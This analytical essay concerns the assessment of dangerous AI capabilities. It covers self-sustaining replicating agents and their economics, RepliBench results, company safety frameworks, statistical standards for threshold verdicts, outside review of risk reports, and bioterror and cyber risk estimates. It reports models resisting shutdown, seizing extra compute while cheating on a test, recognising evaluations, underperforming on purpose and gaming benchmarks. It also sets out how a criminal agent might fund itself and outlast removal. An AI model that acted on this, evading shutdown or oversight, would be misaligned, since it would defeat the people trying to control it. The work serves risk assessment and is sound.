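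In a borderline case, a criminal group might pay an agent's bills and move it whenever a provider closes an account. That agent would be very hard to stop, and Google warned in its 2024 framework that autonomous activity backed by well-equipped bad actors might be especially difficult to constrain. But the agent isn't operating on its own, because it would stop running if the group lost interest. An assessor should record such a system as dangerous but not self-sustaining.

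Evaluators also have to state which opponents the agent can outlast. Almost any agent with two hosting accounts can survive the loss of one. Surviving a former owner who knows its passwords is harder, and surviving cloud companies and banks that share information with the police is much harder still. The toughest opponent is a government that orders every supplier to cut the agent off, although its orders may not be enforceable abroad.

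AI models have resisted being shut down in some experiments. This is evidence about what they tend to do, but only weak evidence that they could succeed against people determined to stop them. An AI also doesn't need to value its own survival to start gathering resources. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who reviewed METR's 2026 findings on AI agents inside AI companies, argues that a model might seize extra computing power because developers reinforce it for solving problems by any means it can find. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this explanation, since the models were trying to cheat on a test, not to escape shutdown.

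### What replication tests have found

In 2023 METR gave four early agents twelve tasks related to autonomous replication, and they completed only the easiest, but that result is now outdated.

RepliBench, which AISI introduced in 2025, is more informative. It has 20 tests covering skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI tracked progress on 11 of them, which cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping access to those machines. Each model normally had ten attempts per task. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

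Models' success varied between stages, which the average doesn't show. According to AISI, the best models of mid-2025 were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access. An AI trying to replicate would have to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing. A model that succeeded 90% of the time at each of two stages and 30% at each of two others would average 60%, but it would complete the whole sequence only about 7% of the time if the stages were independent. The tasks were also simplified versions of the real ones. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

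As of December 2026, the 2025 RepliBench results offer little reassurance on the point that mattered most, which is whether a model can keep its access to machines. Doing so takes many of the same skills as breaking into a network, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, which no model could have done in 2025. Nobody was monitoring that network, but many rented servers aren't monitored either. Late-stage scores on RepliBench have probably risen a great deal, so it is a mistake to cite the 2025 results as evidence that a current model can't replicate.

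RepliBench also tests the parts separately. No public test has shown one agent earning its income, paying for its own hardware, repairing itself and surviving removal attempts in a single continuous run. A complete test would be risky, because testers might be unable to stop an agent that passed it on the open internet. They could instead test the agent in two stages. To learn whether it can support itself, they could give it real money and real customers for several months, with a reliable off switch and no instruction to resist being shut down. They could then move it to an isolated copy of several cloud providers, where a team of defenders tries to remove it. An agent that did well in both tests might still fail when it had to earn money and hide at the same time, since customers have to be able to find it.

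### Whether an agent could pay for its own computing

A strong open-weight model typically needs a server with about eight data-center chips. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $17,500 a month (8 × $3 × 730 hours). At $2 an hour it costs about $11,700, and at $5 about $29,200. To break even, the agent must earn enough each month to cover the server plus whatever it pays for accounts, software and human help, which these figures leave out.

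The best public evidence on what agents can earn is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

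If a typical project pays $200 (another assumption), the agent needs about 88 successful projects a month to cover a $17,500 server.

| Success rate | Projects the agent must attempt each month | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 3,520 | 117 |
| 21% (Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) | 419 | 14 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 213 | 7 |

In a little over a year, the workload needed to break even has fallen from an unrealistic amount to one a small agency could handle. One server can work on many projects at once, so the computer probably isn't what limits how much work the system can do.

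The table overstates how well the agent could support itself, though. Fable 5.2 is a closed model, so nobody can simply rent a server and run it. Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, so the 21% row is probably too high even for the best of them. The agent is also given its projects in the index, while a freelancer has to find clients, agree on terms and collect payment. A freelancer whose work fails more than half the time will also get bad reviews and demands for refunds.

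Competition may be an even bigger problem. If an open-weight model can do a job well, the client can run the same model, or pay a little for access to a better one, and has no reason to hire an anonymous agent for $200. The price of such work should fall toward the cost of the computing it uses, leaving the agent unable to accumulate anything. As AI improves, then, the success rates in the table may keep rising while the fees for the work collapse.

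A dishonest agent avoids this problem, because fraud and theft don't depend on a client choosing the best supplier. It might also use computing it doesn't pay for. The most plausible self-sustaining AI is therefore a criminal one, and tests of honest freelance work probably understate how close such a system is. These tests are still worth running because they are legal, realistic and easy to score, but a system's failure to break even on them is only modest reassurance.

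### When a population of copies would grow

An agent that just breaks even can't spread, and removal attempts will wear it down. Let R be what each copy earns in a month, C what it costs to run, and s the share of copies that defenders remove each month before they earn anything. If the surviving copies spend all their income on rent, the number of copies changes each month by a factor of

(1 − s) × R / C.

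The population grows only if income funds new copies faster than defenders shut down old ones. If each copy earns 20% more than it costs to run, the population can lose up to a sixth of its copies every month without shrinking. If defenders remove half of all copies every month, each survivor has to earn twice its costs to keep the population level.

Starting from 100 copies, the formula gives these populations after a year:

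| Income as a multiple of cost | 5% removed each month | 20% removed each month | 50% removed each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54 | 7 | None |
| 1.2 | 482 | 61 | None |
| 2.0 | About 221,000 | About 28,000 | 100 |

Small differences in income and removal determine whether a population dies out or grows explosively, and this is the main reason people disagree so sharply about replication. People who expect slow, patchy removal and high criminal income will picture the bottom left of the table, while those who expect thin margins and competent cloud providers will picture the top right. Neither group has good data, because nobody has measured R or s for a real population of this kind.

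The largest figure, 221,000 copies, can't be taken literally. At $17,500 each, renting hardware for that many copies would cost nearly $4 billion a month and tie up about 1.8 million data-center chips. Long before the population got that large, R would fall because the copies would be competing for the same clients or victims, and s would rise because they would be much easier to notice. A growing population will therefore tend to level off, and a small one may be harder to eliminate than a large one because it gives investigators less to find.

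The formula also assumes that defenders catch copies one at a time. Copies of the same agent are likely to share habits, software and payment arrangements, so whatever exposes one may expose the rest. If defenders have a 5% chance each month of catching every copy, rather than catching 5% of the copies each month, the population has only a 54% chance of surviving the year, even if it grows well in the meantime. But to eliminate the population, defenders have to find every copy, including any inactive backup with enough money to start again. An estimate of persistence should therefore include both how fast defenders can shrink the population and how likely they are to eliminate it.

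### Why company policies give this threshold little weight

Replication used to have a firmer place in these policies. The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, included autonomy as one of four risk domains. A model reached the autonomy level if it could expand its "effective capacity in the world" by acquiring resources on its own and using them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. This is close to the definition of self-sustaining AI, but without the clause about defending itself. Google reasoned that such a model could adapt to many harmful uses and that a shortage of resources would not limit it.

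Google DeepMind later dropped the level. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a summary in a database of AI policy documents, the next version assessed risks from misuse and from deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Version 3.1 also lacks the level, and its list of past changes gives only dates for versions 2.0 and 3.0, with no mention of the removal.

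The most likely explanation is that Google moved the concern from misuse to misalignment and changed it in the process. The 2024 document listed the level under misuse and named misaligned AI as a subject for later versions. When Google added that subject, it asked whether a model has enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. That question is reasonable for a model inside a company, where the computers are already running and the developer pays for them. But it doesn't replace the old level, because a stealthy model may be unable to earn money, and a model could run a profitable business openly in a country that leaves it alone.

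In April 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. It set thresholds only for self-improvement, explaining that the threat models for the other two were "not yet sufficiently mature". If models make progress on replication, OpenAI plans to make it a full category.

A capability gets a threshold only if it poses a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't specify which of these five criteria replication fails. The risk seems plausible, and RepliBench is strong evidence that the relevant skills can be measured. Computer worms spread by themselves long before 2021, but they didn't earn money or rewrite their plans, so the risk is at least partly new. Severity and remedy are more doubtful, and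 both depend on the population figures that nobody has.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, under loss of control, gives a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures" as an example of its highest tier. This is a better test of self-sustaining AI than the research category, because it includes an opponent. But it is only an example, and the tier is exploratory and also requires a model to surpass the best human experts at most complex projects. A fairly mediocre agent could be very hard to remove without coming close to that tier.

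The weakness extends beyond two companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described research directions instead of making commitments. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Google's missing level looks like an example of this.

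### How much a self-sustaining AI would matter

Commentators immediately disagreed about OpenAI's decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new research categories. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that it is "doomed" to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", above all with autonomous replication. He argues that a capable adversary won't limit itself to the routes its opponents have already mapped. This is a good argument for caution, but it can't justify a threshold on its own, because it applies to any capability whose dangers are vague.

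If copies live entirely by theft and rent their servers at the price assumed above, each must steal at least $210,000 a year. At that rate, about 4,800 copies would steal $1 billion a year. The Frontier Governance Framework counts losses as severe from that amount, although it means losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, and stealing $200 billion a year would take about 950,000 copies. Even if victims lost ten times what the copies gained, causing that much loss would take 95,000 copies on some 760,000 chips. It seems very unlikely that so many copies could keep renting hardware while the authorities looked for them. Fewer copies would be enough if each stole more, but on these rough numbers OpenAI has a fair case that replication alone falls short of its threshold.

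Expert opinion is of limited help here. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 272 specialists put "dangerous capabilities" among the AI risks likely to do the most severe harm by 2030. That category includes deception and cyberattack skills as well as self-proliferation, so the result can't be attributed to self-proliferation alone. The same experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, so those estimates do little to distinguish one risk from another. Almost none of the 200 large companies in the study publicly acknowledged the category, but the sample included only listed companies and so left out several leading AI developers.

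The strongest reason to care about replication is that it makes an AI's other dangerous capabilities harder to contain. Most plans for dealing with a harmful AI assume that somebody can eventually turn it off. A hundred copies of an agent with modest skills and no off switch would be a nuisance, comparable to an unusually stubborn gang of fraudsters, but if they could also attack power grids, they would be an emergency that nobody could end by turning them off. The number of copies hardly matters in that case, so the calculation above, which rests on theft, doesn't weaken this reason for concern.

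This suggests treating self-sustaining AI mainly as an aggravating factor. If an assessor finds that a system can earn enough money to keep itself running and can withstand a cloud provider's attempts to remove it, they should raise their estimate of the danger from its other capabilities, even if the finding alone would not trigger any response. OpenAI already has a similar rule for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category. It has no such rule for replication, and its definition of replication excludes agents that keep themselves running by hacking, which would be the most worrying kind.

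## How to reach a verdict when the tests are imperfect

An assessor can get a verdict wrong by missing a dangerous capability or by declaring one that the system lacks. After a miss, the developer releases the system without the safeguards it needs. The developer of a closed model can add them later, once someone notices the mistake, but nobody can add them to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. After a false alarm, the developer delays a useful product, pays for safeguards it doesn't need and turns away legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. If false alarms are frequent, people also stop taking the thresholds seriously.

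How sure an assessor needs to be depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the system has the capability, M the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and F the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Treating the system as over the threshold is the cheaper policy on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the assessor should treat the threshold as crossed at any probability above about 5% (1/21). At a probability of 10%, nine out of ten such verdicts would be false alarms, but giving them would still do less harm on average than withholding them. M, the harm from a miss, is an average that includes the cases in which nobody misuses the system, so it is far smaller than the harm from a pandemic.

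OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous systems that set off an alarm. Lowering the score that triggers an alarm raises recall but usually lowers precision, so improving both requires a better test.

### Who has to prove what

Under a standard of "shown to have crossed", whoever thinks the system is dangerous, such as a safety team, a regulator or an outside critic, must prove it. Limited evidence counts in the system's favor, so a developer benefits from testing and publishing little. Under "cannot rule out", the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to release the system. Limited evidence then leads to safeguards, so the developer has a reason to pay for better tests.

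The choice of standard can decide the verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An assessor using "cannot rule out" as the standard would treat that threshold as crossed, while one using "shown to have crossed" would not, even if both assessors agreed with the whole review.

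"Cannot rule out" is the better standard for deciding on safeguards, because it lets a developer act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical for more than three weeks before it concluded that the model met the threshold. But nobody can rule anything out with certainty, so the threshold's definition has to include how much confidence is enough. And once models pass every available test, they all get the verdict "cannot rule out", whether they are just over the threshold or far beyond it. "Shown to have crossed" is more useful for telling the public what AI can now do, and an assessor can report both verdicts.

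OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model, having fixed in advance the scores that would suggest a threshold has been reached. If a model scores below them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may conclude that the model is not High or Critical and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. Deep dives take more work, so it is sensible to reserve them for models that raise concern, but if the automated tests miss a capability, there may be no deep dive to find it.

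### Which way each flaw points

A flawed test is still useful if the assessor knows whether it tends to overstate or understate what systems can do. If it tends to understate ability, a high score is strong evidence that a system has the ability. If it tends to overstate ability, a low score is strong evidence that the system lacks it.

A system looks less capable than it is when testers do a poor job of drawing out its abilities, which is called elicitation. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and tests with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If it plans to release a model's weights, it may also need to retrain the model as an attacker could. Google notes that other people may put much more effort into bringing out a dangerous ability than the company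 puts into testing for it. AI research is an exception, because Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so its own progress is good evidence of what its models can do. Developers don't have this evidence for biological weapons or attacks on power grids, because they aren't attempting either.

Questions that leak into training data make a system look more capable, as happened with Astra's first score on browser flaws. If a system does badly even on questions it has probably seen, the assessor can be fairly confident that it lacks the ability. In tests of behavior, by contrast, a model that has learned to pass the test looks safer than it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

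Benchmarks understate the abilities of systems that get full marks, because the score shows only a minimum level of ability. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on trends, a little information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success. Such judgments may well be right, but other assessors can't easily repeat them.

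Tests can also be easier or harder than reality. A test is too easy if it supplies a clear description of the problem or leaves out the defenders, and too hard if it forbids retries and human help that a real attacker would have. Some tests are both, like AISI's hardest network, which was easier than reality because it had no human defenders and harder because it had no old equipment. When flaws point in opposite directions, an assessor can't correct the result by adding a margin on one side. Testers need to remove one flaw, for example by adding human defenders, and see how much the result changes.

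Models may also look less dangerous than they are because they recognize a test and behave better in it, or because they underperform on purpose. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### What a run of failures proves

Even a test with none of these flaws can mislead if it includes too few attempts. Suppose a system makes 60 independent attempts at a task and fails every time. A system with a true success rate of 5% would do this about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). So at 95% confidence, the testers can rule out success rates above about 5%, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the highest success rate compatible with n failures in a row at that confidence level is about 3/n.

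Lower success rates can still be dangerous. If a system succeeds on 1% of independent attempts, it has a 55% chance of failing all 60 attempts in the test (0.99⁶⁰), but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest success rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
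|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The number of attempts testers need therefore depends on how many an attacker could make. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, testers would need to see about 2,840 failures in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest network cost $168. At that price, 2,840 attempts would cost about $480,000, which a leading developer could afford. Nobody could run thousands of attempts at making a virus in a laboratory, but few attackers could make even 100. At the 4.9% success rate, an attacker limited to three attempts would have about a 14% chance of success, so 60 failures are much more reassuring about biology than about hacking.

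These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a system fails 60 times on one network because of a single defense it can't get past, the testers have learned little about how it would perform on other networks. They would learn more from three attempts on each of 20 networks. They should also record where each attempt stopped. A system that failed 60 times at the last step is much closer to success than one that failed 60 times at the first, and a small improvement might be enough for it to succeed.

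The same arithmetic applies to safety records. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. If they had used it for six weeks, that record would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one major incident every two weeks. The record does show that the chance of an incident per use is tiny, since a popular model handles an enormous number of requests. But it provides little evidence about situations that didn't arise in those weeks.

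### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

Trials of uplift have the same problem. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. When a trial finds no significant effect, the AI may make no difference, or it may make a difference that the trial was too small to detect.

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone and 10% can do it with an AI. The AI has doubled their chance of success, which should matter for any biology threshold. But a trial with 75 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference at best about one time in five. To detect the doubling four times in five, researchers would need about 435 people in each group. Rare successes are hard to study because most participants fail with or without the AI.

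An assessor should therefore look at the whole confidence interval. Before the trial, the researchers could state the largest uplift they would accept, say 1.5 times the baseline success rate, and then report "no dangerous uplift" only if the entire interval was below that limit. The trial with 153 novices would not support that conclusion, because its interval went up to 2.62. The models in that trial would pass if the standard were "shown to have crossed", but not if it were "cannot rule out".

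Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by measuring intermediate steps as well as final success, or by choosing a task that more people complete. If half of the internet group succeeded and the AI raised this to three quarters, about 58 people per group would be enough to detect the effect four times in five. But an easier task is less like making a weapon, so the more precise result would be less relevant. A very large trial can find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter. In either case, the size of the effect matters more to the verdict than whether it is significant.

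### Safety margins and repeat tests

Developers can allow for these errors by acting before a system reaches the threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These alert thresholds can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores.

The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover both the progress models make between assessments and any capability the testers failed to elicit. Suppose scores on a test rise by three points a month, full assessments are four months apart, and better tools could add another five points. The margin should then be at least 17 points (3 × 4 + 5). If progress doubles to six points a month, the margin has to grow to 29 points, or the assessments have to be two months apart. Google's framework allows for both responses.

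This matters because progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a margin that used to give six months' warning would give only three.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but a company could also raise the threshold every time a model reached it. Anyone checking Google's record should therefore ask for the earlier alert thresholds and the reasons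 for each change.

In April 2026 Google also introduced "tracked capability levels", which have their own safeguards and mark significant risks that begin below the critical levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as misalignment and automated AI research, but not cyberattacks.

Margins work best when progress is gradual. In its August risk report, Anthropic says its argument is limited partly because relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. A sudden 30-point improvement would exceed a 17-point margin. Testing partly trained versions of a model would help developers notice a jump before the model was finished.

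A verdict also goes out of date. Google reassesses a released model if a new version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. OpenAI tests on more occasions, including when it lets customers retrain a model, releases a model's weights, or finds that a smaller model derived from it is unexpectedly capable. Neither rule covers tools that other people publish later, although OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests as needed. A firmer rule would make each verdict expire, perhaps after six months, and require the developer to repeat the tests with the best tools then available. Before an open-weight model is released, the assessor should estimate how much future tools will add to its capabilities, because the developer can't recall the weights once they are public.

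### What outside review adds

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how a reviewer can accept a verdict while rejecting much of the argument for it. The review concerned catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which is closer to Anthropic's sabotage threshold than to any of the three October 2025 definitions.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. Anthropic's case on misalignment consists of eight main claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the misalignment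 it knows about.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

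How long the low rating will last depends on the reason for it. If models are safe because their training has given them good aims, a more capable model trained in the same way may be safe too. But if they are safe because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each improvement in capability weakens the argument. The fact that METR and Anthropic agreed on "low" doesn't, by itself, show which reason applies.

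The doubt about Anthropic's methods matters just as much. An assessment is informative only to the extent that it would have come out differently if the risk had been high. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. Suppose the company's methods would rate the risk "low" 90% of the time when it is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating should then reduce the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If the methods would miss a high risk only 5% of the time, the same rating should reduce it to about 1%. An outside reviewer is in a better position than the company to estimate how often the methods would miss a high risk, because the company chose the methods and wants to release the model.

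The October review was limited because it was fairly brief, it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. However, Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during its check. METR had much more access for the November assessment of automated research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Deeper access let METR reach a better-informed conclusion, but the redactions meant readers had to take more of it on trust.

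Outside review can also improve a company's case. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR then issued an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. She argues there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute. This objection is stronger against audits of misalignment than against audits of capability, because a reviewer with access to a model can repeat an attack on a test network, count the successes and, if the developer set a limit beforehand, check whether the count exceeds it.

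## How to turn a capability finding into an estimate of risk

Two models can cross the same biology threshold but pose very different risks. One might run only on its developer's servers, behind good filters, while anyone can download the other's weights. The capability finding is the same for both because it describes what a person could do with the model.

To estimate the risk a model adds, an assessor needs the number of serious attempts per year and the chance that each succeeds, both with and without the AI, as well as the harm from one success. The formula given earlier, D × (n₁p₁ − n₀p₀), combines these into the added expected harm.

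In an invented example, people make ten serious attempts a year to start an epidemic. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the AI and 0.5% with it, and each success kills a million people. The expected toll is 0.01 successes and 10,000 deaths a year without the AI, and 0.05 successes and 50,000 deaths with it, so the AI adds 0.04 successes and 40,000 deaths a year. These figures are averages. With the AI, nobody would die in about 19 years out of 20, and a million people would die in the other year.

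| Change to the invented example | Expected deaths the AI adds each year |
|---|---|
| No change | 40,000 |
| One attempt a year instead of ten | 4,000 |
| Success rises only to 0.2% | 10,000 |
| A success kills 100,000 people | 4,000 |
| A success kills ten million people | 400,000 |
| The AI draws in 20 more attackers, who do as well as the others | 140,000 |
| The AI draws in 20 more attackers, who succeed 0.2% of the time | 80,000 |

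A risk estimate depends as much on the number of attempts and the number of deaths per successful attack as on the chance of success, and an assessor has to get those two numbers from history, intelligence work or expert judgment. An easier method may increase attempts by tempting people who would never have tried the hard one. If success becomes five times as likely and attempts triple, the total risk rises fifteenfold.

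Multiplying uncertain inputs also makes the result more uncertain. If the plausible range for each of three inputs spans a factor of ten, the range for their product spans a factor of about 50, assuming the errors are independent and so partly cancel. If all three guesses were wrong in the same direction, the range would span a factor of 1,000.

### Safeguards that sometimes fail

The example assumes that every attacker gets the AI's full help. If only a fraction f of them get past the safeguards and the rest do no better than before, the added risk is f times as large. At f = 10%, the 40,000 expected deaths fall to 4,000.

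An assessor should measure f per attacker, not per request. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. Using 88% for f instead of 10% raises the estimate of added deaths from about 4,000 to about 35,000. Closing the accounts of people who trip the filter may therefore do more good than slightly improving the filter. For an open-weight model, f is close to 100%.

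Safeguards also do less to reduce the risk from attackers drawn in by the AI's reputation. Suppose the AI attracts 20 new attackers, and safeguards stop 90% of all attackers from getting its help. The original ten attackers will try with or without the AI's help. If the newcomers who don't get help give up, the AI adds 14,000 expected deaths a year. If they carry on without help, at the original 0.1% chance of success, the AI adds 32,000.

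### Cyberattacks and recovery

Attacks on infrastructure are far more frequent than attempts to start an epidemic. Most of the harm from these attacks is economic, and much of it stops when service returns. The harm from one successful attack is therefore roughly the daily cost of the outage multiplied by its length in days, plus the cost of repairs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers make 200 serious attempts a year on large operators and that AI raises their chance of success from 0.5% to 2%. Suppose also that each successful attack causes a three-day outage costing $500 million a day. Excluding repair costs, AI adds three successful attacks and $4.5 billion in losses a year. If operators learn to restore service in one day, the added loss falls to $1.5 billion, even though the model and its safeguards have not changed.

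An assessor can also check the estimate more easily when events are frequent. The example predicts four successful attacks a year, and if that is right, the chance of a year with none is less than 2%. But in the epidemic example, there is about a 60% chance of no successes in a decade, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence against the estimate.

The average doesn't show how the losses are spread over time, though. A loss of $4.5 billion a year could mean three ordinary outages every year, or one $450 billion collapse per century when a flaw in widely used software lets an attacker hit hundreds of operators at once. Most governments would worry more about the collapse. Attempts that exploit the same flaw are not independent, and the chance of success can also fall during the year as victims repair the flaws that attackers have used.

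### Harm without an attacker

A self-sustaining AI may cause harm without anyone attempting an attack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the common term "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. For a self-sustaining AI, the calculation starts instead with the yearly chance that the system gets loose, by accident or because somebody releases it. The harm then builds up month by month until someone removes the last copy.

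Let H be the harm in the first month, g the monthly growth in the number of copies, and q the chance each month that defenders eliminate them all. If each copy does a constant amount of harm, the expected total is

H / (1 − (1 + g)(1 − q)).

Suppose 100 copies each steal $17,500 a month, enough to rent the server assumed earlier, and q is 5%. If the population doesn't grow, the expected total theft is $35 million. If there is a 2% chance each year that such a population starts, the risk is $700,000 a year, which is trivial. Growth of 3% a month raises the expected total to about $81 million. At 10% a month, the formula has no finite answer, because each month adds more expected harm than the one before. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how large the assessor thinks the population could get.

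If the copies can also attack power grids, the assessor should raise the cyber estimate too, because outages last longer when operators can't get rid of the attacker.

### Published estimates of epidemic risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most complete public attempt at this kind of calculation. It covers attacks by individuals or very small groups, and leaves out states and accidents. The model has six inputs: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus, the share who could do so without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. Righetti drew the values from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

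Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a known virus. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. Without further safeguards, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grows proportionally less than the number of capable people because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable are each less likely to try than those who were already capable.

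The effects of ability and willingness multiply here, as in the invented example. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share willing to try, to one in a million, kept them below 33,000. Raising both took them above 100,000. An uplift trial measures ability and gives almost no information about willingness, so an estimate based on it alone could be far too low.

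The central figures may also understate the average. The median of Righetti's simulations for the scenario with AI is 14,000 deaths a year, and the 90% range is 1,200 to 305,000. In a distribution this lopsided, a few very bad possibilities pull the average well above the median. If the distribution is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is about four times the median. The average is the right figure to use when comparing expected deaths with a limit.

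Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to review the model. Their median estimates were slightly lower than Righetti's, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The reviews support the model less than this closeness suggests, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first and some of their ranges for the same input did not overlap.

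Respondents to larger surveys have directly estimated the probability of an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before and after they learned the results of the trial with 153 novices.

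| Source | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance if AI has a stated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | Human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5%, if AI matches the best team of virologists on a written test |
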